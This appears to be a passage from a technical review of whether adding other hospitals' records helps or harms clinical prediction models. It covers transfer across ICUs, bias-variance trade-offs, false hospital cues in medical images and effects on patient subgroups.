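Even after tuning, scores were not comparable between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

Many developers never test their models at another hospital. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026) reviewed 75 studies and found external validation in 27.

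### Outcomes that depend on the hospital

How well a model transfers also depends on what it predicts. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* (2024) tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will soon need intensive or routine care. The models, trained on many institutions, did very well on other patients from many institutions but much worse at a single new hospital, where models built by the same method from local records did well. The researchers suspect that the models transferred poorly because of the outcome they predict. Whether a child goes to intensive care depends on free beds, nursing staff and local rules as well as on the illness, so two hospitals could send the same child to different places.

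At the other extreme, *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* (Sumsion, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used doctors' notes, diagnosis codes and prescriptions to identify patients whose doctors had diagnosed heart failure. A model trained at Massachusetts General Hospital had an AUC of 0.927 at Beth Israel Deaconess, also in Boston, and one trained at Beth Israel Deaconess had an AUC of 0.968 at Massachusetts General. The most useful features were phrases such as "congestive heart failure", which doctors at both hospitals use in the same way.

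## Does adding another hospital's records help or hurt?

Some researchers report clear gains from adding another hospital's records, and others report losses. Their results often differ because they start with different amounts of local data, or because some compare the combined model with a model trained locally and others with a model trained elsewhere.

### Adding one hospital to 1,500 local records

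In experiments by Shen and colleagues, adding hospital 443's records to hospital 243's raised the AUC of a logistic regression at hospital 243 by 0.08, but adding them to hospital 420's lowered the AUC there by 0.01.

Chance could produce changes of roughly this size. At most of these hospitals, a test set of 400 contains 20 to 40 deaths. If the true AUC is 0.84, the standard error of a measured AUC (its typical distance from the true value) is about 0.056 with 20 deaths and 0.040 with 40. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, because a patient who is hard to rank lowers both scores. With 30 deaths and a correlation of 0.8 between the two measured AUCs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03. Five repetitions would cut this to about 0.013 if each used different test patients. But the hospitals are small enough for randomly drawn test sets to overlap, so the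 real figure is probably between 0.013 and 0.03.

A loss of 0.01 at hospital 420 is therefore indistinguishable from no change. The gain of 0.08 at hospital 243 is probably real, but the true gain may well be smaller. The measured gain is three to six standard errors, which would be too large to attribute to chance in a single comparison. But it is one of 132 comparisons, and the largest of 132 random differences would typically be about 2.6 standard errors, or 0.03 to 0.075.

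Shen and colleagues also added three hospitals at once, raising the training set from 1,500 records to 6,000. For hospital 199, they chose the added hospitals by how similar their records were to its own.

| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own records | 0.842 |
| Its own and the three most similar hospitals' | 0.855 |
| Its own and a mixture from all the other hospitals | 0.842 |
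| Its own and the three least similar hospitals' | 0.826 |

The gain and the loss are each about 0.015, so neither is convincing alone, although the results are in the order we would expect if similarity matters. More surprisingly, the mixture gave no improvement despite having four times as much data. Hospital 443, whose records helped hospital 243 so much, was one of the three least similar to hospital 199.

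### A model from many hospitals against a local one

An older study had much more favourable results for shared data. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) used 50,106 stays at 46 eICU hospitals. They trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals to predict death in hospital, then tested it on the other half.

The researchers also trained local models at hospital 73, the largest of the test hospitals. They set aside 500 patients for testing and added the others to the local model's training data 200 at a time, repeating the procedure 50 times with the patients in a different order. The local model's AUC rose from 0.614 to 0.796 after 2,400 patients. The outside model's AUC was 0.849 throughout. Two other hospitals showed similar patterns.

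The outside model's AUC stayed constant because Johnson and colleagues used the local records only to recalibrate the model, not to train it. They fitted a logistic regression whose only input was the model's prediction, so the ranking of patients stayed the same.

The experiment compared direct transfer with local training and didn't include a model trained on both sets of records. The results support the claim that a model trained at about 23 other hospitals ranked patients better than one trained on 2,400 local records. That claim is narrower than Johnson and colleagues' conclusion that hospitals can gain a lot by pooling their data.

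A local model was also hard to train at Hospital 73 because so few of its patients die. The first 200 patients probably included fewer than ten deaths, and the model had 82 features.

### Septic shock in Boston and Amsterdam

Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) did include all three kinds of training in a more recent study, *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*. They trained a recurrent network on MIMIC-III from Boston, on the Amsterdam database, and on both together. The network estimates every hour whether a patient will develop septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis.

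| Tested on | Trained on the same database | Trained on both | Trained on the other database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.830 | 0.746 | 0.595 |
| Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.844 | 0.765 |

Tan, Froese and colleagues conclude that pooled training improved robustness, and it did compared with direct transfer, raising the AUC by 0.15 in Boston and 0.08 in Amsterdam. But a hospital with this much data could train a local model instead, and the pooled model did worse than the local one in both places.

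It is unclear how much worse the pooled model performs. The local AUC for Boston comes from the 2019 paper that introduced the network, so differences in how the two teams prepared the data may explain part of the 0.084 gap. In Amsterdam, the same team ran all three versions and the gap was 0.041, but the 95% intervals overlap (0.861 to 0.909 for the local model and 0.792 to 0.896 for the pooled one).

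The pooled model also had an AUC of 0.860 on the two test sets combined, higher than its AUC on either one alone. This is misleading, because a combined AUC can be high even if the model is mediocre at each hospital. The label was positive for 8.8% of the hours in the Boston test set and only 0.55% in the Amsterdam one. Boston had 93% of all the positive hours but only 43% of the negative ones. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Boston hour above every Amsterdam hour, would have an AUC of about 0.75. The network could probably tell the databases apart, because 86.5% of the values for one common kidney test are missing in Amsterdam, compared with 0.5% in Boston.

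### Seven databases, with and without the others

Burger, Sergeev and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024). They converted intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China to a common format and trained models on each database alone, on all of them together, and on all except the one used for testing. The table gives the AUCs of their boosted trees for predicting decompensation (usually defined as death within the next 24 hours). The stay counts are from Londschien and colleagues, who used a later version of the same collection.

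| Tested on | Stays | Local data only | All databases | Other databases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (US) | 188,257 | 0.958 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 93,679 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | 33,586 | 0.945 | 0.951 | 0.928 |
| SICdb (Salzburg) | 27,115 | 0.888 | 0.909 | 0.844 |
| AUMCdb (Amsterdam) | 22,897 | 0.959 | 0.952 | 0.913 |
| PICdb (Chinese children's hospital) | 13,516 | 0.903 | 0.888 | 0.796 |
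| Zigong (China, patients with infections) | 2,583 | 0.922 | 0.803 | 0.724 |

Adding the local data to the other databases always helped, by 0.005 to 0.092, but adding the other databases to the local data helped only in Switzerland and Salzburg.

Burger and colleagues tested three more outcomes: circulatory, lung and kidney failure. With the same type of model, adding the other databases lowered the AUC for all four outcomes in both eICU and MIMIC-IV, by 0.004 to 0.019. It raised the AUC for all four in Switzerland and Salzburg, by 0.001 to 0.021, and had mixed effects in Amsterdam.

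The amount of local data can't be the only explanation, because Zigong has by far the fewest stays and lost the most AUC. A pooled model for Zigong is trained almost entirely on patients from elsewhere, most of whom came to intensive care for reasons other than infection. The children's hospital also lost AUC on three of the four outcomes, including 0.092 for respiratory failure. These two databases have the smallest test sets, so their results are the least precise. For decompensation in Zigong, however, the pooled version was worse for six of the seven model types.

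### Three ranges of local data

Londschien and colleagues measured how the value of outside data changes as a hospital collects more of its own. They used nine databases with about 400,000 patients and treated each in turn as the target. They called the other databases "external data". For each target, they drew random samples of 25, 35, 50, 70, 100 and more local patients, and compared three models:

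- an external model, which is a set of boosted trees trained only on other databases
- a refitted model, which keeps the external trees but adjusts their outputs to fit the local patients
- a local model, trained only on the local patients

One curve plots the error in predicting a patient's creatinine 24 hours ahead in eICU against the number of eICU patients available for training. Error is measured as the mean squared error of the predicted logarithm of creatinine, so lower is better.

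The external model's error stays the same as eICU patients are added, because it uses none of them. The local model's error starts much higher and falls as patients are added. With only a few local patients, the external model has the lowest error of the three, because refitting it to such a small sample mostly fits noise. With somewhat more, the refitted model has the lowest error.

With more local patients, the local model's error also falls to the flat line, so training on local patients alone is as good as using the external model alone. Londschien and colleagues use the number of local patients at this point to measure the value of the external data. Refitting the external model on local data is still better than either. With even more local patients, the local model overtakes the refitted one too, and the external data no longer help. The refitted model's trees still split patients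 at thresholds chosen for other hospitals, and with enough local data it is better to choose new ones.

For five of the six main databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they added nothing once data from 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. These ranges cover four prediction tasks: creatinine, lactate, acute kidney injury and circulatory failure.

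The external data were less useful for Salzburg, and much less useful for the Chinese children's hospital, where a local model trained on only about 100 patients matched the external model for creatinine and lactate. The average patient there is less than a year old, and the typical (geometric mean) creatinine value is about 0.7, compared with 1.3 in eICU, so much of what a model learns from adults is of little use.

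The upper thresholds are rough. Only 8,946 patients in the Amsterdam database and 11,719 in the Swiss one have the creatinine outcome, so any crossing point beyond those numbers comes from extending a fitted curve. In eICU, the "local" patients come from more than 200 hospitals, so its curve doesn't show how many patients a single hospital would need.

Predicting deaths probably takes more local patients than predicting creatinine. In eICU, 97,458 patients supply 377,230 creatinine values to learn from, nearly four each. A model that predicts death in the ICU gets only one label per stay, and few of those labels are deaths. External data could therefore remain useful at larger numbers of local patients in the mortality task that Shen and colleagues studied.

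The curves also don't cover simple pooling. With 1,000 local patients and 300,000 external ones, a pooled model learns almost entirely from the external patients, while refitting uses the local patients to correct the result. Londschien and colleagues show when external data contain useful information, but a hospital that only pools its records with that data may not benefit.

Other researchers have found that outside data help most when local data are scarce. Burger and colleagues trained neural networks on the other databases, then adjusted them with Swiss data. These networks beat ones trained from scratch on Swiss data when up to tens of thousands of Swiss admissions were available for training. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports that pretraining on pooled data improved mortality prediction, especially with fewer than 5,000 local records.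 MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* describes a study in which hospitals trained a model together without sharing patient records. The model's advantage narrowed as the target hospital's own data grew.

### The square-root rule

The value of external data also depends on how much of it there is. Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, trained a large model on 650,000 stays and tested it at hospitals that had supplied no training data. According to Londschien and colleagues, they found that quadrupling the external data improved predictions about as much as doubling the local data. The value of N external patients, measured in local patients, is then

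value = k × √N,

where k depends on the task and on how similar the hospitals are. If 100,000 external patients are worth 3,000 local ones, 400,000 would be worth 6,000, and it would take 10 million to be worth 30,000. Each additional external patient is worth less than the one before.

The formula has no upper limit, so it can't hold for every kind of external data. If there is concept shift between two hospitals, no number of records from one will produce a perfect model for the other. The formula is more plausible when the external data grow by including more hospitals, because the target hospital is then more likely to resemble some of them.

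### Why the studies disagree

The five main studies differ in what they added and in how much local data they began with.

| Study | Local records in training | Records from elsewhere | Test patients or stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 1,500 | 1,500 from one hospital, or 4,500 from several | 400 at the target hospital |
| Johnson and colleagues | None in the outside model, up to 2,400 in the local one | Half of the 46 hospitals | 500 at hospital 73 |
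| Tan, Froese and colleagues | 40,248 in Boston, 17,902 in Amsterdam | The other city's records | 7,546 in Boston, 3,358 in Amsterdam |
| Burger and colleagues | Most of a whole database | All the other databases | The rest of that database |
| Londschien and colleagues | 25 upwards | Five or six databases | 15% of the target database |

Most of the results fit the three ranges. Johnson and colleagues had few local patients and very few deaths, and the external model performed better. In the comparison by Burger and colleagues, eICU and MIMIC-IV are larger than the size at which external data stop helping, and pooling slightly lowered their AUC. The Swiss, Salzburg and Amsterdam databases are near that size, and pooling mostly helped a little or made almost no difference. The septic shock study also had enough Boston records for a local model to perform better.

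Salzburg fits the pattern less well. Londschien and colleagues found that external data were worth less there than for the other main databases, but Salzburg gained the most from pooling in Burger and colleagues' comparison. The two teams used different features and mostly different outcomes, which may explain the difference.

The 1,500 local records that Shen and colleagues used should be few enough for outside data to help. But they added only one to three hospitals, while Londschien and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of external patients. If 300,000 external patients are worth 5,000 local ones, which is within the range for the main databases, then by the square-root rule 1,500 external patients are worth 5,000 / √200, or about 350 local ones. Going from 1,500 to 1,850 local patients would probably raise the AUC by less than 0.01, which is too small a gain to detect reliably with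 a test set of 400 patients.

This extrapolates far from a rule that a different team found with different outcomes. But by the same calculation, a mixture of 4,500 records would be equivalent to records from about 600 local patients, which would explain why it did not help hospital 199.

It doesn't explain the gain at hospital 243. Even half of the measured 0.08 gain is far more than 350 typical local patients would probably add. Hospital 443's records must have been unusually useful there, or hospital 243's own records must have been unusually poor for training.

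## Why can more training data make a model worse?

When a hospital adds another hospital's records to its training data, its model learns from more patients, so chance has less influence on the predictions. But the added records also shift the predictions towards what is true at the other hospital. The model gets worse when the harm from this shift outweighs the benefit of more patients. This trade-off is easier to work out for estimating a hospital's death rate, which is a simpler task than predicting which patients will die.

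### Estimating one death rate

Suppose a hospital has records for n patients and adds records for m patients from another hospital, where the true death rate differs by d. If f = m / (n + m) is the added patients' share of the pooled data, the pooled estimate of the first hospital's death rate is off by f × d on average.

Chance adds a further error. If s² is the variance of one patient's outcome, the variance of an average over n + m patients is s²/(n + m), which equals (1 − f)s²/n. Together,

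average squared error = f²d² + (1 − f)s²/n.

The bias term, f²d², is negligible while f is small, so the first few added patients almost always help. The error is lowest at the share

f = s²/(2nd²).

When the added hospital's share of the training data is twice the share that minimizes error, the error is the same as it was without the added data. Any larger share increases it. If the best share is at least one half, pooling never increases the error, however many patients the hospital adds.

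If the hospital has n = 1,000 patients and a true death rate of 8%, then s² = 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736 (assumed here to be the same at both hospitals). An estimate from that hospital's patients alone has a typical error of 0.86 percentage points.

| Death rate at the added hospital | Typical error with 1,000 added patients | Best number to add | Pooling does harm beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | 0.73 points | about 1,350 | no limit |
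| 6% | 1.17 points | about 100 | about 225 |
| 1.9% (as at hospital 73) | 3.1 points | about 10 | about 20 |

Adding a thousand patients from the other hospital reduces the error only if that hospital's rate is within about 1.2 percentage points of 8%. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) calls this kind of limit a "bias threshold", the largest bias at which combining the data is still better than using the unbiased data alone.

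However many records another hospital adds, they are equivalent to only a limited number of local patients. An estimate from unlimited added patients alone would still be off by d, which is also the typical error of an estimate from s²/d² local patients. Records from the hospital at 7.2% are therefore equivalent to at most 1,150 local patients, and those from the hospital at 1.9% to at most 20.

As the hospital collects more of its own records, the useful share shrinks toward zero. With the other hospital at 7.2%, the best share is 57.5% for n = 1,000, 5.75% for n = 10,000 and about 0.6% for n = 100,000. The gain shrinks too. At n = 10,000, adding the best number of patients lowers the typical error by less than 2%, and adding more than about 1,300 raises it. Londschien and colleagues found the same progression across three ranges of local data.

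*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that predict events in adult intensive care. Across three health systems and 12 prediction tasks, models trained on all the systems' data did only modestly better than models trained on one system's complete data. The benefit was clearest when local data were limited.

In practice a hospital doesn't know d. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (Chen, Zhang and Ye, 2021) studies the same problem for drug trials, where researchers can combine a small randomised trial with a large set of ordinary patient records that may be biased. If researchers knew the size of the bias, they could get close to the best possible accuracy by pooling all the data when the bias is below a threshold and using the trial alone otherwise. A method that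 doesn't use the size of the bias can be nearly as accurate, but it generally can't produce a valid confidence interval that narrows to match the gain in accuracy. A hospital could therefore gain from pooling and still be unable to tell how accurate its pooled estimate is.

### From a death rate to a prediction model

A prediction model has to estimate many numbers from the same patients, so chance matters more. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, derived the prediction error of a linear regression fitted to a small data set and a larger, possibly biased one. For plain pooling of two hospitals with the same mix of patients, their result simplifies to

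average squared error = f²b² + (1 − f)ks²/n,

where k is the number of weights in the model and b is the typical gap between the two hospitals' true risks for the same patient.

With 52 features and a constant, k is 53. Using the same s² and n = 1,000, a local model's predicted risks have a typical error of about 6.2 points. Adding 1,000 patients lowers it to 5.1 points if b is 5 points, but raises it to 6.7 if b is 10. The break-even gap is about 8.8 points, compared with 1.2 points for the death rate. Real models are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which reduces the chance error, so their break-even gap would be smaller. But a model with many weights and few patients can still benefit from data from hospitals unlike its own.

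These formulas measure errors in the predicted risks. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, so it falls mainly when the hospitals differ in which patients are at higher risk.

### An error that falls and then rises

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, showed that a classifier's error can first fall and then rise as out-of-distribution samples are added. In their simplest example, the classifier sorts points on a line into two classes by choosing a cut-off. The classes have means of −5 and 5, and each has a standard deviation of 10. In the out-of-distribution data, both classes are shifted by 1.6.

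With 100 target points, the error was lowest when the training set also contained 28 shifted points. The death-rate formula, with s = 10 and d = 1.6, gives a similar answer of about 24. But the effect is tiny. The formula that De Silva and colleagues derived gives an error of 30.94% with no added points, 30.93% with 28, and 31.08% with an unlimited number. The example therefore proves that error can fall and then rise as shifted points are added, but not that the change matters much.

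They also trained neural networks to tell birds from cats in pictures. Adding pictures rotated by a small angle steadily reduced the error on upright ones. With larger angles, the error fell and then rose as more were added. At 60 and 135 degrees, a network trained on 20 rotated pictures for every upright one did worse than a network trained on fewer rotated ones.

Error does not always rise. Adding pictures from another collection, ImageNet, steadily improved a network's performance on the target collection, though more slowly than adding target pictures did. The fall in error was also weaker or absent when there were many target pictures, as we would expect from the formula for the best share.

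Pre-training, randomly altering the training images and tuning the training settings did not prevent the rise in error. Giving the target samples more weight did, but this requires knowing which samples are out-of-distribution. De Silva and colleagues consider that unrealistic for many data sets, though a hospital that pools records usually knows where each one came from.

In a more extreme example, Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to 10 points from sin(x), the target, and then added 90 points from −sin(x). The two sources have the same inputs but opposite outcomes, so they differ only by concept shift. The error on the target rose as the training set grew. A flexible model that averages the points near each x would predict about zero after 10 added points and about −0.8 sin(x) after all 90.

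### Divergence between training and test data

Shen and colleagues also give a more general argument, based on how much the training data differ from the test data. They measure this difference with an f-divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. The best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions P and Q, the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over records x drawn from P.

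Their Lemma 1 covers a training set built by adding one source after another. Write δ(new) for the divergence between the newest source and the test data, and δ(before) and δ(after) for the divergence between the training set and the test data before and after adding it. If the training set then contains n records, of which n(new) come from the newest source, the lemma states that

if δ(new) − c × n/n(new) ≥ δ(after), then δ(after) ≥ δ(before).

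If the new source is far enough from the test data, adding it leaves the training set at least as far from the test data as it was before. The divergence of a mixture is never more than the weighted average of its sources' divergences and is usually less. The constant c is a correction equal to this difference.

For example, suppose a hospital with a death rate of 8% adds an equal number of patients from one with a rate of 1.9%, and we compare only death rates. The KL divergence from the target is 0.0357 for the added hospital and 0.0072 for the mixture, whose death rate is 4.95%. The weighted average of the two hospitals' divergences is 0.0178, which is 0.0106 more than the mixture's, so c is 0.0106. The left-hand side of the condition is 0.0357 − 2 × 0.0106, or about 0.0145, which is more than 0.0072, so the lemma applies.

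An increase in divergence doesn't necessarily mean the model gets worse. If the training set starts with the target hospital's own records, its divergence starts at zero, so adding any hospital that differs will increase it. The hospital with a death rate of 7.2% increases divergence and meets the lemma's condition, yet adding it improved the estimate in the worked example. Divergence measures the pull towards the other hospital but not the benefit of having more patients.

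To connect divergence with performance, Shen and colleagues cite an earlier theorem:

error on the test data ≤ error on the training distribution + discrepancy + λ.

The discrepancy is a distance between the two distributions that can't exceed a corresponding f-divergence, and λ is the lowest combined error a single model can achieve on both. A larger divergence therefore raises an upper limit on the error, but the error can still fall. The limit also doesn't include the number of training records.

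Limits of this kind can be very loose. De Silva and colleagues calculated a similar one for their classifier, but it was far too high to be informative and did not follow the fall and rise in the true error. With 100 target points, no added data and 95% confidence, one term in their formula alone is about 2.2, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

### Adding sources in turn or growing a mixture

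Shen and colleagues tested the argument on US census data by training models to predict whether a person in South Dakota had an income above or below a cut-off. They compared two ways of building up to 16,000 training records. The sequential version used 4,000 South Dakotan records first, then added 12,000 from California. The mixture version kept the training set 25% South Dakotan and 75% Californian at every size.

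Adding the Californians in sequence lowered accuracy in South Dakota for four of the five types of model.

| Model | Change in accuracy after adding California |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −2.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | −2.6 points |
| Neural network | −2.7 points |
| Nearest neighbours | −3.5 points |
| XGBoost (another version of boosted trees) | no significant fall |

As Californian records were added, the training data's KL divergence from the South Dakotan test data rose. In the mixture version, the divergence stayed constant and accuracy rose steadily as the training set grew. Between 4,000 and 16,000 records, XGBoost's accuracy rose by 1.8 points and nearest neighbours' by 1.5.

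Mixing is not a better strategy just because its accuracy rises steadily. A mixture of 4,000 records contains only 1,000 South Dakotans, so it starts from a worse position. At 16,000 records, both versions have 4,000 South Dakotans and 12,000 Californians, so their models should be about equally accurate. The paper's text lists final accuracies that differ by up to 3.6 points, and the direction of the differences contradicts the sentence that introduces them. The gaps between the two lists almost match the losses in the table, so the figures given for the mixture may be the accuracies before California was added. Either way, the listed accuracies are not a sound basis for comparing the two versions.

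The same added records improved accuracy on people drawn from all the available states. As the training set grew from 4,000 to 16,000 records, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.4% and gradient boosting's from 78.9% to 80.2%. So a national agency and South Dakota's own government could reasonably disagree about whether the Californian data had improved the model.

The choice of state also mattered. Records from Louisiana helped about as much as a mixture from states near South Dakota, such as Nebraska and Iowa. South Dakota's own records from later years helped most, but only slightly more than Louisiana's.

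### False cues

Pooling records can do harm by averaging two hospitals that differ, and it can also create a pattern that exists in neither. If a disease is more common at one hospital, any sign that a record came from there will predict the disease in the pooled data.

Suppose a target hospital and an added hospital each supply 1,000 patients, with death rates of 8% and 2%. One blood test is missing for 30% of patients at the target hospital and 90% at the added one, for reasons unrelated to illness. In the pooled data, 3.5% of patients without the test die (42 of 1,200), compared with about 7.3% of those with it (58 of 800). A model could learn that a missing test halves the risk, although it makes no difference within either hospital. The 30% of target-hospital patients without the test would then get risk scores that are too low.

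Researchers have studied this mostly in medical images. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed signs of pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A neural network could identify the hospital of more than 99.9% of these X-rays, partly from a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

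To isolate the effect, the team built training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate but different rates at the two sites. They tested each network on new X-rays from both sites together and on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai, NIH) | AUC on the two training sites together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
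| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1%, 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1%, 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the gap in pneumonia rates between the training sites widened, the network seemed to perform better on those sites, but its scores in Indiana were lower than when the rates were equal. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. For example, the 95% interval for the score of 0.650 runs from 0.548 to 0.752.

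With the natural rates, pooling did little harm. The pooled network had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai, compared with 0.802 for a local network, and 0.733 at the NIH, compared with 0.750 for a local one. In Indiana its AUC was 0.815, higher than that of a network trained on either site alone. A strong false cue in the training data therefore doesn't always make a pooled model worse than a local one.

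Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, looked for such harm more systematically. They took four collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For each label, they trained a network on one collection and then on that collection plus a second, and tested both networks on patients from both. They split the test patients into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy of the worst group. (Shen and colleagues use the same term for groups defined by race.)

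Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though the added data came from one of the two hospitals in the test. When the team kept the training set the same size, the share rose to 51%.

To check whether false cues were responsible, Compton and colleagues identified the patients a network would get right if it predicted disease from the hospital alone. If hospital A has more of the disease, these are the diseased patients at A and the healthy ones at B. In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose for these patients and fell for the others, as it would if the network were using the hospital as a cue. The team also removed healthy patients from the collection with less disease until the rates matched. This improved the network in 45 of the 47 settings, but it then did better than a network trained on one collection in only 33 of them.

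Extra data almost always helped networks detect enlarged hearts, which are easier to recognise, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies more on which hospital a patient came from when the disease itself is hard to see. A simpler cause could explain part of the drop in performance. Adding a dataset with few sick patients can make a network flag fewer patients at every hospital, so it misses more of the sick ones.

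More recently, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss only on patients from the target site, a breast-screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador with few suspicious cases. The study added abnormal cases from a Chinese collection and a collection of scanned film to the programme's training data.

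| Training data | AUC | Share of suspicious cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian programme only | 0.737 | 66% |
| With Chinese cases | 0.644 | 55% |
| With scanned-film cases | 0.640 | 55% |
| With both | 0.620 | 53% |

Although the images were all prepared the same way, a model could tell the three collections apart almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.9998. Every normal image came from Canada, so any sign that a training image came from another country meant it was abnormal, but this cue was useless on the Canadian test set.

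The added sources contain no normal cases, which makes the false cue as strong as it can be. The team also trained only the last layer of an existing network, and a fully retrained network might behave differently. Their significance tests treated each patient's four views as independent, which makes the p-values too small. Even so, the losses of 0.09 to 0.12 are large.

### Are false cues a problem in health records?

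The three studies of false cues all concern images, and health records may behave differently. Records do carry signs of their origin. In the septic shock study by Tan, Froese and colleagues, one common kidney test was missing far more often in Amsterdam than in Boston. But a model gains less from recognising the hospital when death rates are similar. If two hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients and have death rates of 5% and 10%, ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.59. With rates of 1.9% and 10%, the AUC is 0.68, still well below the 0.861 in the pneumonia data.

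Bohlen and colleagues found that differences in data collection between hospitals can produce features that make models transfer less well.

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) directly tested the effect of recording habits by comparing models that predicted death in intensive care from patients' measurements, with and without information about which measurements staff had taken and when. The extra information improved predictions in MIMIC-IV but not in eICU, where the AUC was 0.8192 without it and 0.8179 with it. Log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, rose by 0.001 in eICU, with a 95% interval that included zero. When every hospital was given equal weight, the rise was 0.003 and the interval excluded zero. The extra information helped in 57% of the 79 larger hospitals and in 48% of all hospitals.

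These changes are far smaller than the losses in mammography. They also come from moving a model between databases, so they show that recording habits are an unreliable cue but don't measure how much the cue harms a pooled model. Adding MIMIC-IV to the training data didn't clearly help in eICU either.

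## Why can some patient groups gain while overall accuracy falls?

Adding another hospital's records can improve a model for one group of patients and harm it for another. Overall accuracy mostly follows the largest group. If every test patient belongs to exactly one group, then

overall accuracy = w₁ × Acc₁ + w₂ × Acc₂ + …,

where w is a group's share of the test patients and Acc is the share of that group the model classifies correctly. The same formula gives the change in overall accuracy when two models face the same test patients.

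At hospital 199, 96.2% of patients are White and 1.7% are Black. Suppose an added hospital raises accuracy by 15 points for Black patients, lowers it by 1 point for White patients and changes nothing for the rest. Overall accuracy weights each group by its share of patients, so it changes by 0.017 × 15 − 0.962 × 1, or about −0.7 points. Black patients would need a gain of about 57 points to offset a one-point loss among White patients. At hospital 443, where 52% of patients are Black and 43% are White, the same two changes would raise overall accuracy by 7.4 points.

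The overall AUC is not an average of the groups' AUCs, because it also compares patients from different groups. At hospital 167, 7.3% of patients are Black. If death rates are similar across groups, both patients are Black in 0.5% of the pairs, so the overall AUC depends very little on how well the model ranks Black patients against each other.

### Gains and losses in the ICU experiments

Tan and colleagues found several hospitals where a group's results and the overall results moved in different directions when they added another hospital's records.

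| Target hospital | Model and measure | Overall | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 458 | Logistic regression, accuracy | Rose with every addition | White and Black rose, "Other" fell with nearly every addition |
| 420 | Logistic regression, accuracy | Rose | White rose, Black and "Other" sometimes fell sharply |
| 199 and 338 | LSTM, accuracy | Barely changed or fell | Black rose greatly |
| 167 | Logistic regression, AUC | Rose with every addition | Black fell with every addition |

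Hospitals 199 and 338 are the only ones where a group gained while overall accuracy stayed flat or fell. In the other rows, overall accuracy improved but a minority did not benefit. At hospital 420, Black and "Other" patients sometimes did worse even when the extra 1,000 records came from that hospital.

Despite these cases, Tan and colleagues report no considerable trade-off between subgroup and overall performance. They plotted each data addition's effect on a group against its effect on all patients and drew the Pareto frontier, the set of additions that no other addition beats on both measures. The additions that helped a group most generally did not worsen performance for other patients.

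This is less reassuring than it sounds because white patients make up 63% to 96% of the total at 11 of the 12 hospitals, so for them the two axes measure nearly the same thing. The frontier also consists of the additions that turned out best on the test patients, and a hospital choosing beforehand might pick one that isn't on it.

### One model for groups that differ

Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Striving for data-model efficiency*, call this kind of harm a "negative data externality". It occurs when adding randomly drawn records from some source, without changing the training method, raises the expected error for some group. They give two simulated examples in which a model fits one straight line to data from groups A and B.

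In one example, the outcome changes with the input at the same rate in both groups but starts from a different level in each, so no single line fits both. Adding records from group B pulls the fitted line away from group A, so A's error grows with B's share of the data. The medical equivalent would be two groups whose patients have different risks of death despite having the same vital signs and test results. Letting the model set a separate level for each group removes the harm.

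In the other example, the true line is the same for both groups, but group B's outcomes are noisier and its inputs cover a narrower range. Adding a small or moderate number of records from B makes the model worse for A, while adding a very large number makes it better. A simple average behaves the same way. Averaging 100 readings with a standard deviation of 1 gives an estimate with a typical error of 0.10. Adding 100 readings with a standard deviation of 10 raises the error to 0.50. With 1,000 noisy readings the error is still 0.29, and it drops below 0.10 only with more than 9,800. The remedy here is to give the noisy records less weight rather than train separate models, which would lose the benefit of adding many records from B.

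Rolf and colleagues also prove that the harmed group's results could improve by at least the size of the harm. A developer can use a model trained on the smaller data set for that group and keep the pooled model for everyone else, so no other group loses anything. Adding data that helps most patients and harms a few therefore does not by itself force a choice between them.

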